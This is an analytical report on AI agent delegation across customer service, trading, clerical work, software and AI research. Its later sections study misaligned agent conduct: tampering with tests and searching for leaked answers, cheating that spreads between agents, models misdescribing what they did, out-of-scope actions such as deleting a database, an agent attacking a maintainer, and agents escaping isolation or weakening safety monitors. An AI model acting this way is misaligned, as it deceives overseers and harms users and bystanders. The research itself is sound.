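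The chatbot's workload kept growing, and by November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations still rose over the year, from $42 million to $50 million a quarter. But its active users grew by 32%, so spending per user fell by about 10%, from roughly 49 cents to 44. That saving is modest given that the chatbot handled most enquiries, perhaps because the remaining enquiries took longer to resolve and because the figure includes other operations.

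Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers complained that Klarna's chatbot gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested an early version, found that it quoted documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. Yet Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with people, both before and after Siemiatkowski's admission. Either the scores didn't measure something that mattered to customers, or most customers had only simple questions and their scores outweighed those of the minority who didn't.

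Employment data suggest that call centres in general are using fewer people, but not drastically fewer. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the 62 earlier quarterly readings, which go back to 2009. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

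In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in line with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. This comparison is more informative than the timing because a general downturn would have hit both kinds of work. Still, the figures cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other ways of saving labour. The large operator TP, for example, is aiming for €150 million to €170 million in annual savings from a programme that combines AI with ordinary cost-cutting.

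Headcount also measures delegation poorly because AI can create call-centre jobs in some places. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that better translation makes it easier to trade labour across borders. A company might use AI to move calls to a cheaper country and still have a person answer every one. The 5.3% fall could therefore reflect a lot of automation offset by growth elsewhere, or only a little automation. The LessWrong essay attributes the slow pace to technology that was not yet good enough, since a low price per call doesn't help if the agent can't resolve the call.

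### When approval takes too long

Trading is a harder case because the losses can be enormous and the company usually can't reverse a trade. Yet firms were already letting software buy and sell shares without human approval years before AI agents existed. Card companies let software block suspicious payments, and advertisers let it bid for space on a web page while the page loads. Most of these programs are not AI agents, but they show when organizations let a machine act alone.

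The four forces explain blocked payments and advertising bids fairly well, because a single bid costs very little and a customer whose payment is blocked can usually try again or call the bank. Speed matters more for trading, where an opportunity can disappear in a fraction of a second.

To include speed in the cost formula, let *D* be the value a company loses by waiting for a check. The check pays for itself when:

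*V* + *D* < *eq*(*L* − *R*)

Waiting an hour to approve the kettle refund costs the online shop almost nothing. But if a trade would earn $2 now and nothing in a minute, a one-minute check costs the firm the whole $2, even if the reviewer works for free. Competition makes this worse, since a firm that waits will lose the trade to one that doesn't. The freedom a firm gives its software can therefore depend on how much its rivals give theirs, which none of the four forces predicts.

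An error at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, showed the danger of this freedom on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, Knight had left an unused function in the router that sent out its orders. In late July, Knight deployed new code incorrectly, and some orders then triggered the old function. That function was defective and could not detect when an order had been filled, so the router kept sending more. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent over 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

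Knight traded more than 397 million shares, was left holding several billion dollars' worth that it didn't want, and eventually lost over $460 million. No one could have approved each order individually, but people had a chance to prevent the losses. According to Investment Executive, the faulty code generated email alerts before the market opened, and Knight did not act on them.

Liability doesn't explain why Knight took the risk. The firm bore the loss itself, and its $12 million penalty was less than 3% of the loss. A better explanation is that the business couldn't have operated if it had to wait for approval, and a failure on this scale seemed unlikely.

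Regulators responded to fast trading with limits that software can enforce. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls against mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds. People decide in advance how much the firm may risk. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule, which was already law when the router failed, but the limits protect a firm only if it builds them properly.

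Cyber defence has the same need for speed, because an automated attack can spread through a network while a defender is still reading the alert. Security software has long quarantined suspicious files without human approval. AI agents probably follow this pattern only in part so far. In Riverbed's survey of IT departments, most respondents wanted systems that run themselves but still required human approval, although the survey covered IT generally rather than security specifically. The need for speed also justifies some defensive actions more than others. Disconnecting one employee's laptop is quick and easy to reverse, so a company might let an agent do it at 3 a.m. without approval. Shutting down the payment system could do as much damage as the attack, so a company has more reason to wake someone first.

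Knight's history is also weak support for giving AI agents this kind of freedom. Engineers can test a fixed trading rule on past data and set limits on the few actions it can take, but an agent that chooses its own steps and uses many tools is harder to test and limit. Speed can explain why a company skips human approval, but the company still needs another reason to trust a system that acts without it.

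### Clerical work that agents could finish

In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) tried to measure what agents could do, regardless of what companies let them do. They had two Claude models rate 18,796 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US database of occupations, by what publicly available agents could do in October 2026. The lowest rating meant an agent had no meaningful role in the task, and the next meant it could help a person do it. Partial delegation meant the agent could carry out substantial steps alone, but a person still had to do or review something essential. Full delegation meant the person only had to assign the task and accept the result. When the models disagreed, the lower rating counted.

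The models rated 47.6% of tasks as suitable for partial delegation and only 2.4% for full delegation. Clerical support workers had by far the largest share of fully delegable work of any major occupational group. The table shows four occupations with the maximum score for work that agents could do at least in part. Its percentages weight important and frequent tasks more heavily.

| Occupation | At least partly delegable | Fully delegable |
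|---|---|---|
| Coding and proof-reading clerks | 100% | 67.7% |
| Contact centre salespeople | 100% | 43.1% |
| Payroll clerks | 100% | 16.1% |
| Database designers and administrators | 100% | 6.4% |

The coding clerks assign codes to records rather than write programs. Based on these ratings, an organization that wanted to hand over whole tasks should start with the clerks' work, not its database team's.

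Language models made the ratings, which vary with the model and its instructions. Weighted by world employment, the share of work that agents could do at least in part was 35.3% according to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 51.4% according to the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. In a check on 1,500 tasks, describing Sonnet as a coding agent instead of giving it neutral instructions raised the unweighted share from 37.6% to 56.8%. A group led by one of the study's authors rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on 71% of them. Of the 50 tasks that the group rated as fully delegable, the models rated 42 as partially delegable. People and models mostly disagreed about whether someone still had to check the work.

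Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found a correlation of 0.69 between their scores for occupations and observed use of Claude. A straight-line relationship with their scores therefore accounts for about half of the variation in use (0.69² ≈ 0.48), so use depends on more than what agents can do.

Part of the contradiction disappears because software leads by volume, not by autonomy. A programmer who hands an agent hundreds of steps and then reviews the result has only partially delegated the work, however many tool calls the agent makes. The ratings give no reason to expect programming to lag in volume.

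Cost explains more of it. The models rated tasks that take a person about 12 minutes as the likeliest to suit full delegation. If a clerk costs $30 an hour, each such task takes $6 of paid time, as in the refund example, so a company needs thousands of these tasks to repay the cost of connecting an agent. The models also flagged access as an obstacle for 64% to 74% of the work in every office group, because the work requires systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach. A coding agent finds most of what it needs in one folder, while a payroll clerk's work may be spread across a bank, a tax authority and several internal databases.

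Office workers used an agent for this kind of work once they had a ready-made one. Business process and operations was the largest category in Anthropic's Cowork logs, far ahead of software. The gap between the ratings and the API logs may therefore mainly reflect who had convenient agents first.

### Other reasons for software's lead

One rival explanation is that engineers build agents, and people build tools for their own problems first. Engineers can also repair a tool that only partly works, while an accountant has to wait for someone else to fix it. If this matters, companies with many engineers should hand programming work to agents sooner than other companies do, even when the work, the tests and the ways to undo a change are the same.

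McKinsey's survey is consistent with that. Technology companies were about three times as likely as financial institutions to be scaling agents in software engineering. Banks' stricter regulation could explain some of the gap, but media and telecommunications companies also lagged well behind. Companies with few programmers also have less to gain, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that people in software-related occupations were the largest group of Claude Code users whose occupation the company could infer. But among sessions that produced code, 34% of theirs had verified success, compared with 29% for everyone else. Verified success means the session achieved its goal and left firm evidence, such as passing tests. If people in other occupations do almost as well once they try, lack of programming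 skill cannot be the main reason they came later. But the non-programmers who chose a coding tool may be unusually capable, so the gap in the wider workforce is probably larger.

Use also spread beyond programmers' core work. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent running software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. This shift is consistent with early users applying a familiar tool to new jobs, but better models could also have caused it.

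Software work is also already digital and mostly text. If that explained its early delegation, other written work should have been delegated just as early, whether or not anyone had tests for it. Legal work, a rough comparison, made up 0.9% of tool calls in Anthropic's API logs, close to legal occupations' share of American employment, which is about 1%. Software's share is high even relative to employment. If software tasks take five times as many calls as others, software's share of tasks would still be about four times computing occupations' share of employment. Being digital and text-based seems close to a requirement for early delegation, but it doesn't explain why organizations delegated so much more software work than legal work.

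AI companies may instead have created programming's lead by choosing to train models for it. Scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). But the companies had a good reason to choose code, since a program can score a model's practice attempts. Their choice may therefore be another effect of easy checking rather than a separate cause.

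Separating the effect of easy checking from the effect of AI developers' choices would require a kind of work that is about as easy to check as code but that developers neglected. Reconciling accounts is a candidate, because a program can test whether two ledgers agree. If accountants began to delegate it only after an AI company trained a model for it, and their own checks had not changed, the developer's choice would have mattered.

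Developers also choose which products to build, and there is somewhat better evidence that this choice matters. Office workers started using Cowork within months of its launch, although the law had not changed and their paperwork had not become easier to check. People also delegated the same kinds of tasks more fully in Claude Code than in chat, though this may be because different people chose each product.

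A company could test whether software leads in delegation because its teams got convenient tools first. It would give the same agent, and the same help setting it up, to randomly chosen software and accounting teams, then compare how much equally easy-to-check work each group delegates. If the accountants caught up, earlier access to convenient tools would explain more of software's lead. If they still delegated less, the cause would lie in the tasks or the people, and giving them a model trained on accounts would show whether capability was the obstacle.

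### Which forces are needed

The explanation needs cost, because the other forces alone would predict that organizations waited to hand over customer service until agents made hardly any mistakes. Checking and undoing are also necessary, but they don't require a test or a reviewer for every action. Klarna relied on averages and handovers, and the market access rule relies on limits set in advance.

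Liability is the weakest explanation of the four. It doesn't explain Knight's risk-taking, and it adds little to the explanation of why support work went to agents early. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño offer some indirect evidence for it. Their models flagged a need for a legally accountable person in 10.8% of clerical work and 44.8% of professional work, and rated very little professional work as something agents could finish alone. However, each model gave the flag and the rating in the same answer, so the two are not independent evidence. Liability still clearly matters where a law requires a person or a particular procedure, as with some credit decisions.

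The explanation should also include speed, for work that loses its value if delayed. The evidence for this comes mainly from older automated systems. Anthropic's logs show cryptocurrency trades made with high autonomy, but these add only a little evidence because nobody knows whether the trades were real. The explanation should also cover who the early adopters are, because the nature of the work cannot easily explain why technology companies are so far ahead of others in delegating the same programming. AI developers' training choices probably mattered too, but there is not yet a good way to separate their effect from the effect of code being easy to check.

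## Misaligned behaviour seen in the first domains

Misaligned behaviour is most likely to show up where agents take the most actions, which for now is software, but it may do more harm elsewhere. A coding agent that cheats on a task may waste a programmer's afternoon, while an agent that misdirects a single payment could cost the company $100,000. The total harm in each domain depends on how often agents act, how much of their work people check, and how much damage each bad action does.

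### A rough accounting

The cost formula counted every error an agent makes, whatever its cause. A similar calculation isolates the harm from misaligned behaviour that nobody catches:

expected uncaught harm = actions × share unreviewed × rate of misaligned action × share never caught × harm per case

The table applies it to one month at a company. All the numbers are invented.

| | Coding | Payments |
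|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Share unreviewed | 30% | 5% |
| Rate of misaligned action | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share never caught | 10% | 50% |
| Harm per case | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| **Expected uncaught harm** | **$3,000** | **$2,500** |

A misaligned payment does 100 times as much harm as a misaligned coding action and, if it escapes review, is five times as likely never to be noticed. Coding agents still cause slightly more undetected harm overall, because they act 100 times as often and people review less of what they do.

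The company's coding agents would take about 100 misaligned actions a month. Reviewers would stop 70, someone would discover another 27 later, and three would go undetected. Its payment agents would take about one a month, which a reviewer would nearly always stop. Reviewers would miss one about every 40 months, at a cost of $100,000. The company would therefore learn most of what it knows about misaligned agents from its programmers.

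These totals assume that reviewers stop every misaligned action they look at. If they miss half, the expected harm rises to $6,500 for coding and $26,250 for payments. Payments looked safer only because of the assumption that people read 95% of them carefully. The careless approvals in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents are a reason to doubt that assumption.

### What nobody has measured

A company can count its agents' actions and, with more effort, work out how many a person reviewed. The rate of misaligned actions is much harder to measure. By the arithmetic behind Cho and Sun's method, a company would have to examine about 23,000 actions and find none misaligned to be 90% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. Examining them at ten minutes each would take more than 3,800 hours.

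Researchers have instead collected incidents. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used AI models to sort screenshots and chat logs that people had posted on X. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system seemed to work against its user's wishes or hide what it was doing. The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, while posts on the subject grew only 1.7-fold. But the number of people using agents also grew quickly, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. It also lacks a total number of sessions, so neither source shows how common such behaviour is.

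*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) analyses 18 incidents from 2026 and cautions that companies' disclosures determine which cases become known. One of its sources does give a total, reporting that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). However, AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent in an accounts department would behave.

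The share of bad actions that is never caught is even harder to measure, because nobody has a record of them. A company could estimate it by planting known bad actions and counting how many go unnoticed, as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands.

### Passing a test without fixing the fault

The best-studied misaligned behaviour in software is reward hacking. Suppose the shop's refund software wrongly accepts claims made more than 30 days after delivery, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. One test submits a late claim for order 1047 and passes if the software refuses it. The agent could correct the date rule, add a line that refuses any claim for order 1047, or rewrite the test so that it passes when the claim is accepted. The test passes in all three cases, but only correcting the rule makes the software refuse other late claims.

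In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often AI models cheat on programming tests. They altered the tests in existing problems to contradict the written instructions, for example by expecting 3 where the right answer was 2. They told the models that the instructions took priority, so a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of problems drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems.

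Small changes to the set-up could greatly reduce cheating. On another set of short problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On a harder set, letting it hand the task to a person cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse on ordinary problems.

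Cheating rates among 2026 models vary just as widely. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to audit 3,810 runs in which agents had passed a benchmark task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, the judges found cheating on 24% of the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1. The rate was 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for its GPT-6 Astra. Most of the cheating consisted of finding the reference solution in the project's saved history. That opportunity rarely exists in real work, where nobody has yet written the fix. Rates were far lower on Terminal-Bench, which has fewer such leaks, at 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% for Fable 5.1.

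Removing the leaked answers does not stop models from looking for them. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that nearly every model searched for a solution on at least some of 20 hard tasks, although the test environment contained none. The models usually made an honest attempt first and began searching when it stalled. They rarely searched on easy problems.

In Anthropic's API logs, people also appear to supervise complex work less closely. Multiplying averages will understate the harm wherever agents misbehave more often on work that people check less. Suppose half of the invented company's coding actions are easy, with 15% unreviewed and no cheating, and half are hard, with 45% unreviewed and cheating in 2 of every 10,000. The averages are the same as in the table, but 45 misaligned actions now go unreviewed each month instead of 30, and the expected harm rises from $3,000 to $4,500.

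Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable safeguard. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which every model examined broke the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter more than ability.

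Training probably causes some of the behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewards a hidden shortcut as much as a real solution, as long as the tests pass. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, cites an experiment in which such training raised the rate of cheating from 0.6% to 13.9%. Gui also considers searching for leaked answers a habit that models learn in badly sealed training environments. If so, the automatic tests that helped make software an early domain for agents may also have made coding agents more likely to cheat.

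### Cheating that spreads between agents

The accounting also treats misaligned actions as independent, which may be wrong when agents work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, registering each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and instructions not to tamper with the tests or write special cases for them. If the task was impossible, the agent was to say so and stop.

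Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and marked code that passed the visible tests as "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That contrast probably exaggerates the effect, since accepted cheats would tend to appear on the problems where cheating was easiest. In a later experiment Vaid controlled what the file contained, and a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The 44% was already high, perhaps because the instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without it, and with an empty file, 4 of 68 did.

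Other models copied their teammates' cheating to different degrees. When it could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Cheats still had some influence on other agents after being caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method that passes the test, and that a rejected cheat still gives them the method. Early warnings worked better. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of its teammates cheated if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if the file already marked it as accepted.

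Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, in which every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Over three more rounds, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30%, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. Cheating carried over more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting new tasks with new agents may therefore limit the spread.

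All of these experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating can also start without being planted. According to tbreak, researchers at Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one agent found a flaw in the proof-checking program. Fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining open problems within 27 minutes. Some agents audited the fakes and complained about them without human prompting.

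For a company, this means misaligned actions may come in bursts. An average of 100 a month could mean about three a day, or none for six months and then 600 in one afternoon. Tests of single agents could miss the danger entirely. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise argues from real cases that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one is safe alone.

### Agents acting out of scope

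Surveys of companies report a lot of misbehaviour but do not separate its causes. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). According to TechInformed, the 65% combines the 29% who reported a measurable effect on their organization and the 36% who reported a near miss that someone caught before it did material harm.

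EMA did the research for Cequence Security, which sells security products for AI agents and benefits if companies worry about the agents. Other surveys had similar findings, though. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions.

Even if the 65% figure is accurate, it is almost no help in estimating how often agents misbehave. An agent that steps out of scope once in 10,000 actions on average has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in its first 10,000. A large company's agents could take that many actions in a day. The figure also combines agents that misread an instruction or had the wrong access rights with any that pursued something their operator did not intend. PocketOS's agent acted out of scope when it deleted the live database, but it seems to have been trying to fix a login problem.

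EMA's findings are more useful for judging how much misaligned behaviour is never caught. Just over 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the previous 30 days, and seven organizations said they most often learned of out-of-scope actions from a customer or partner. Without such records, a company may never find out which kind of failure it had.

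An outsider can also make an agent misbehave. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the hackers hijacked an AI tool as one step in months of preparation. An attacker's instructions can trick even a perfectly aligned model, so the theft is not evidence about misalignment. The rate of such attacks should be estimated separately because it depends on how much an attacker stands to gain, and attackers have far more reason to target payments than bug fixes.

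### Software as a proving ground

Starting with software could be good for safety. Programmers check much of their agents' work and can undo most of it, so they should notice misbehaviour while the harm is still small. AI companies could then correct their models before anyone trusts agents with payments or medical decisions.

The strongest support comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. It used an AI model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 90.5% of these, the agent only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. In 8.4%, it damaged the software or another system in a way that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as publishing a release without permission. The paper calls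 all of these episodes "misalignment", but they include plain errors, such as faulty code.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited use by the company's staff, and that tests before deployment had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures will always appear only once a model handles the full variety of real requests.

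Some evidence suggests that developers can fix the problems they find. Fable 5.1 cheated less than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, and the fact that it passed fewer tasks does not fully explain the drop. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, the cheating rate fell from 67% to 11%. Luo and colleagues did not establish the cause, and the test conditions may have differed between the two models.

### Faults that tests miss

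Tang and colleagues could see how an episode of misaligned behaviour ended in only 9.3% of cases, and in 91.5% of those the agent corrected the problem only after the developer objected. Their method detected episodes only when the developer complained, so it would miss any cheating that fooled the developer. Over the period they studied, the overall rate of episodes fell, but a growing share involved agents breaking an explicit instruction or wrongly reporting success.

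The low damage may therefore reflect developers' attention more than agents' safety. When agents worked from the command line, where people tend to hand over larger jobs, 7.8% of the damaging episodes affected something outside the project, compared with 1.6% in a code editor. As agents produce more than anyone can read, fewer developers will be able to object to what they do.

Tests are a poor substitute for that attention. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, found that agents often made changes nobody had asked for while appearing to finish the task. On coding tasks, some agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases, and the usual tests did not reveal them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study in which agents managed code projects and online shopping under a written policy, and broke that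 policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

A hidden fault in code can also harm people outside the software team. If the shop's agent writes a special case for order 1047 and leaves a fault that wrongly refuses five $60 refunds a day, customers lose $9,000 in a month, not the $1,000 assumed in the accounting. If one of the company's three uncaught coding cases were like this, the month's harm would be $11,000 instead of $3,000. Customers owed refunds would bear the loss, even if the shop had never let an agent decide a refund.

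Widely shared code extends this risk to other organizations. The most serious incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found involved matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. A volunteer maintainer rejected an agent's proposed change, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him. He did not give in, and nothing suggests that the code was harmful, but he was the only reviewer keeping the agent's change from a very large number of users.

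The proving-ground argument is weakest where it assumes that lessons from software carry over to other domains. Bad habits may carry over better than fixes do. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on examples of harmless cheating then cheated more in cases where it would do harm, though all the tasks were artificial and similar in structure. When Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a leaked answer, agents could sometimes still reach it by another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, accepts that learning from deployment can work if developers find the underlying problem, but compares patching each symptom in turn to "sitting on a time bomb".

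Software has so far been a good place to discover misbehaviour that developers can see, but there is much less evidence that it reveals misbehaviour they can't see. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous where people struggle to verify the result, such as in AI safety research. A model that has stopped cheating on software tests could still cheat on work that has no tests, and a company that handed over hiring because its coding agents behaved well would be relying on evidence from work that is much easier to check. Companies could get better evidence by keeping some tests hidden from their agents and accepting code only after it passes them, as Vaid recommends. This would matter most for code that many other systems depend on, including the software that AI companies use to build their next models.

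## AI companies that hand AI development to agents

The companies that make AI agents were among the first to delegate work to them widely, and that work now includes building the next models. Anthropic and OpenAI have published estimates of how much of this work agents do. The figures are high, but they measure different things, and people still direct most of the work.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

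According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A contribution can count as Claude's even if an engineer decided what to build, described it and reviewed the result. Anthropic also reported in the filing that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Research has not sped up 45-fold. Thomas Kwa of METR suggests an explanation using a model in which other work, such as deciding what to test, limits how much code researchers can use. If a researcher splits her time evenly between coding and other work, and every experiment needs both in the same proportion, making coding instant would let her run only twice as many experiments. In this model, most of the extra code must be less valuable than the code engineers used to write by hand, perhaps because they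 now try ideas that once weren't worth the effort. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him. Anthropic estimated in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic also estimates that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. AI "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person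 supervises. At the next level up, AI works with no human involvement.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and did none of it with full autonomy. The index weights tasks by the human working time they take, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rise may look more sudden than it was, because a task can move up a level when Claude's part in it grows from 45% to 55%, and its whole weight then counts towards the 26%. Claude also supplied the ratings, so any bias towards its own contribution would inflate the result.

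METR's outside assessment better shows what this delegation achieves. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the company's historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Globaia, METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

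### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI measures how often agents finish tasks researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

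OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an earlier version of the method. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. These may well be the hardest tasks to check, in which case the results are least informative about the work where mistakes would be hardest to notice.

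OpenAI updated the method for its November figures and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If researchers learn which three-hour tasks agents do well and delegate only those, the success rate rises even if the agents don't improve.

OpenAI's 46% is not comparable with Anthropic's 26%. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to delegate, so it could be high even if they delegated very little. Anthropic's figure covers all its AI research and development, but includes work that people supervised. People also intervened at least once in more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours in the six months before the September report.

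### A partial match with the four forces

From August 1 to October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

Monitoring a training run fits the account well. A researcher can check an alarm by looking at the same data, and reading the data doesn't affect the run. A missed problem can waste a lot of computing time, but the company can usually restart the run.

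The code that serves models fits the pattern less well. Developers can test whether it works and how fast it runs, which should make it a good subject for training, but agents don't always do well at work that a company can test. The tests may miss faults that appear only when many people use the system at once, or the work may depend on details of OpenAI's own hardware.

Researchers may still have good reason to delegate it. With the invented costs for the bug fix, an agent that failed three times in four would cost about $164 per fix, slightly more than the programmer's $150. The agent probably compares better than that, because some of the tasks it didn't finish unaided may have needed only a short correction. OpenAI's researchers also seem to value agents far above their price. Their median use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and in a survey the median researcher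 said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

The four forces are meant to explain which work organizations delegate, so the mix of delegated work tests them better than success rates, which measure what agents can do. In January, OpenAI's researchers used agents mostly for research and infrastructure code. By August they were also using them much more for technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output. The four-forces account predicts this because planning is hard to check. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a plan is much shorter than a program, so planning would look rare even if researchers delegated a lot of it.

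Agents' weaker judgment could also explain this pattern. OpenAI's researchers criticized that judgment in interviews and complained of "AI slop". At Anthropic, Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in research matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Liability explains little of the pattern, because a failed experiment mostly harms the company itself.

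### Why misalignment might matter first here

The argument that misaligned behaviour would matter first in AI development has four premises:

1. Agents inside AI companies have wide access to the companies' systems.
2. Their work shapes later models, so a fault can outlast the agent that caused it.
3. Companies use new models internally before they release them to the public.
4. Competition gives companies a reason to shorten their reviews.

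The evidence for wide access is strong, at least for the summer of 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. EconoTimes also reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The second case may be more worrying for ordinary delegation, because the cybersecurity tests were meant to push models to their limits.

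However, companies can withdraw the access they grant. OpenAI has since isolated risky work more strictly and reduced the standing privileges in its research systems.

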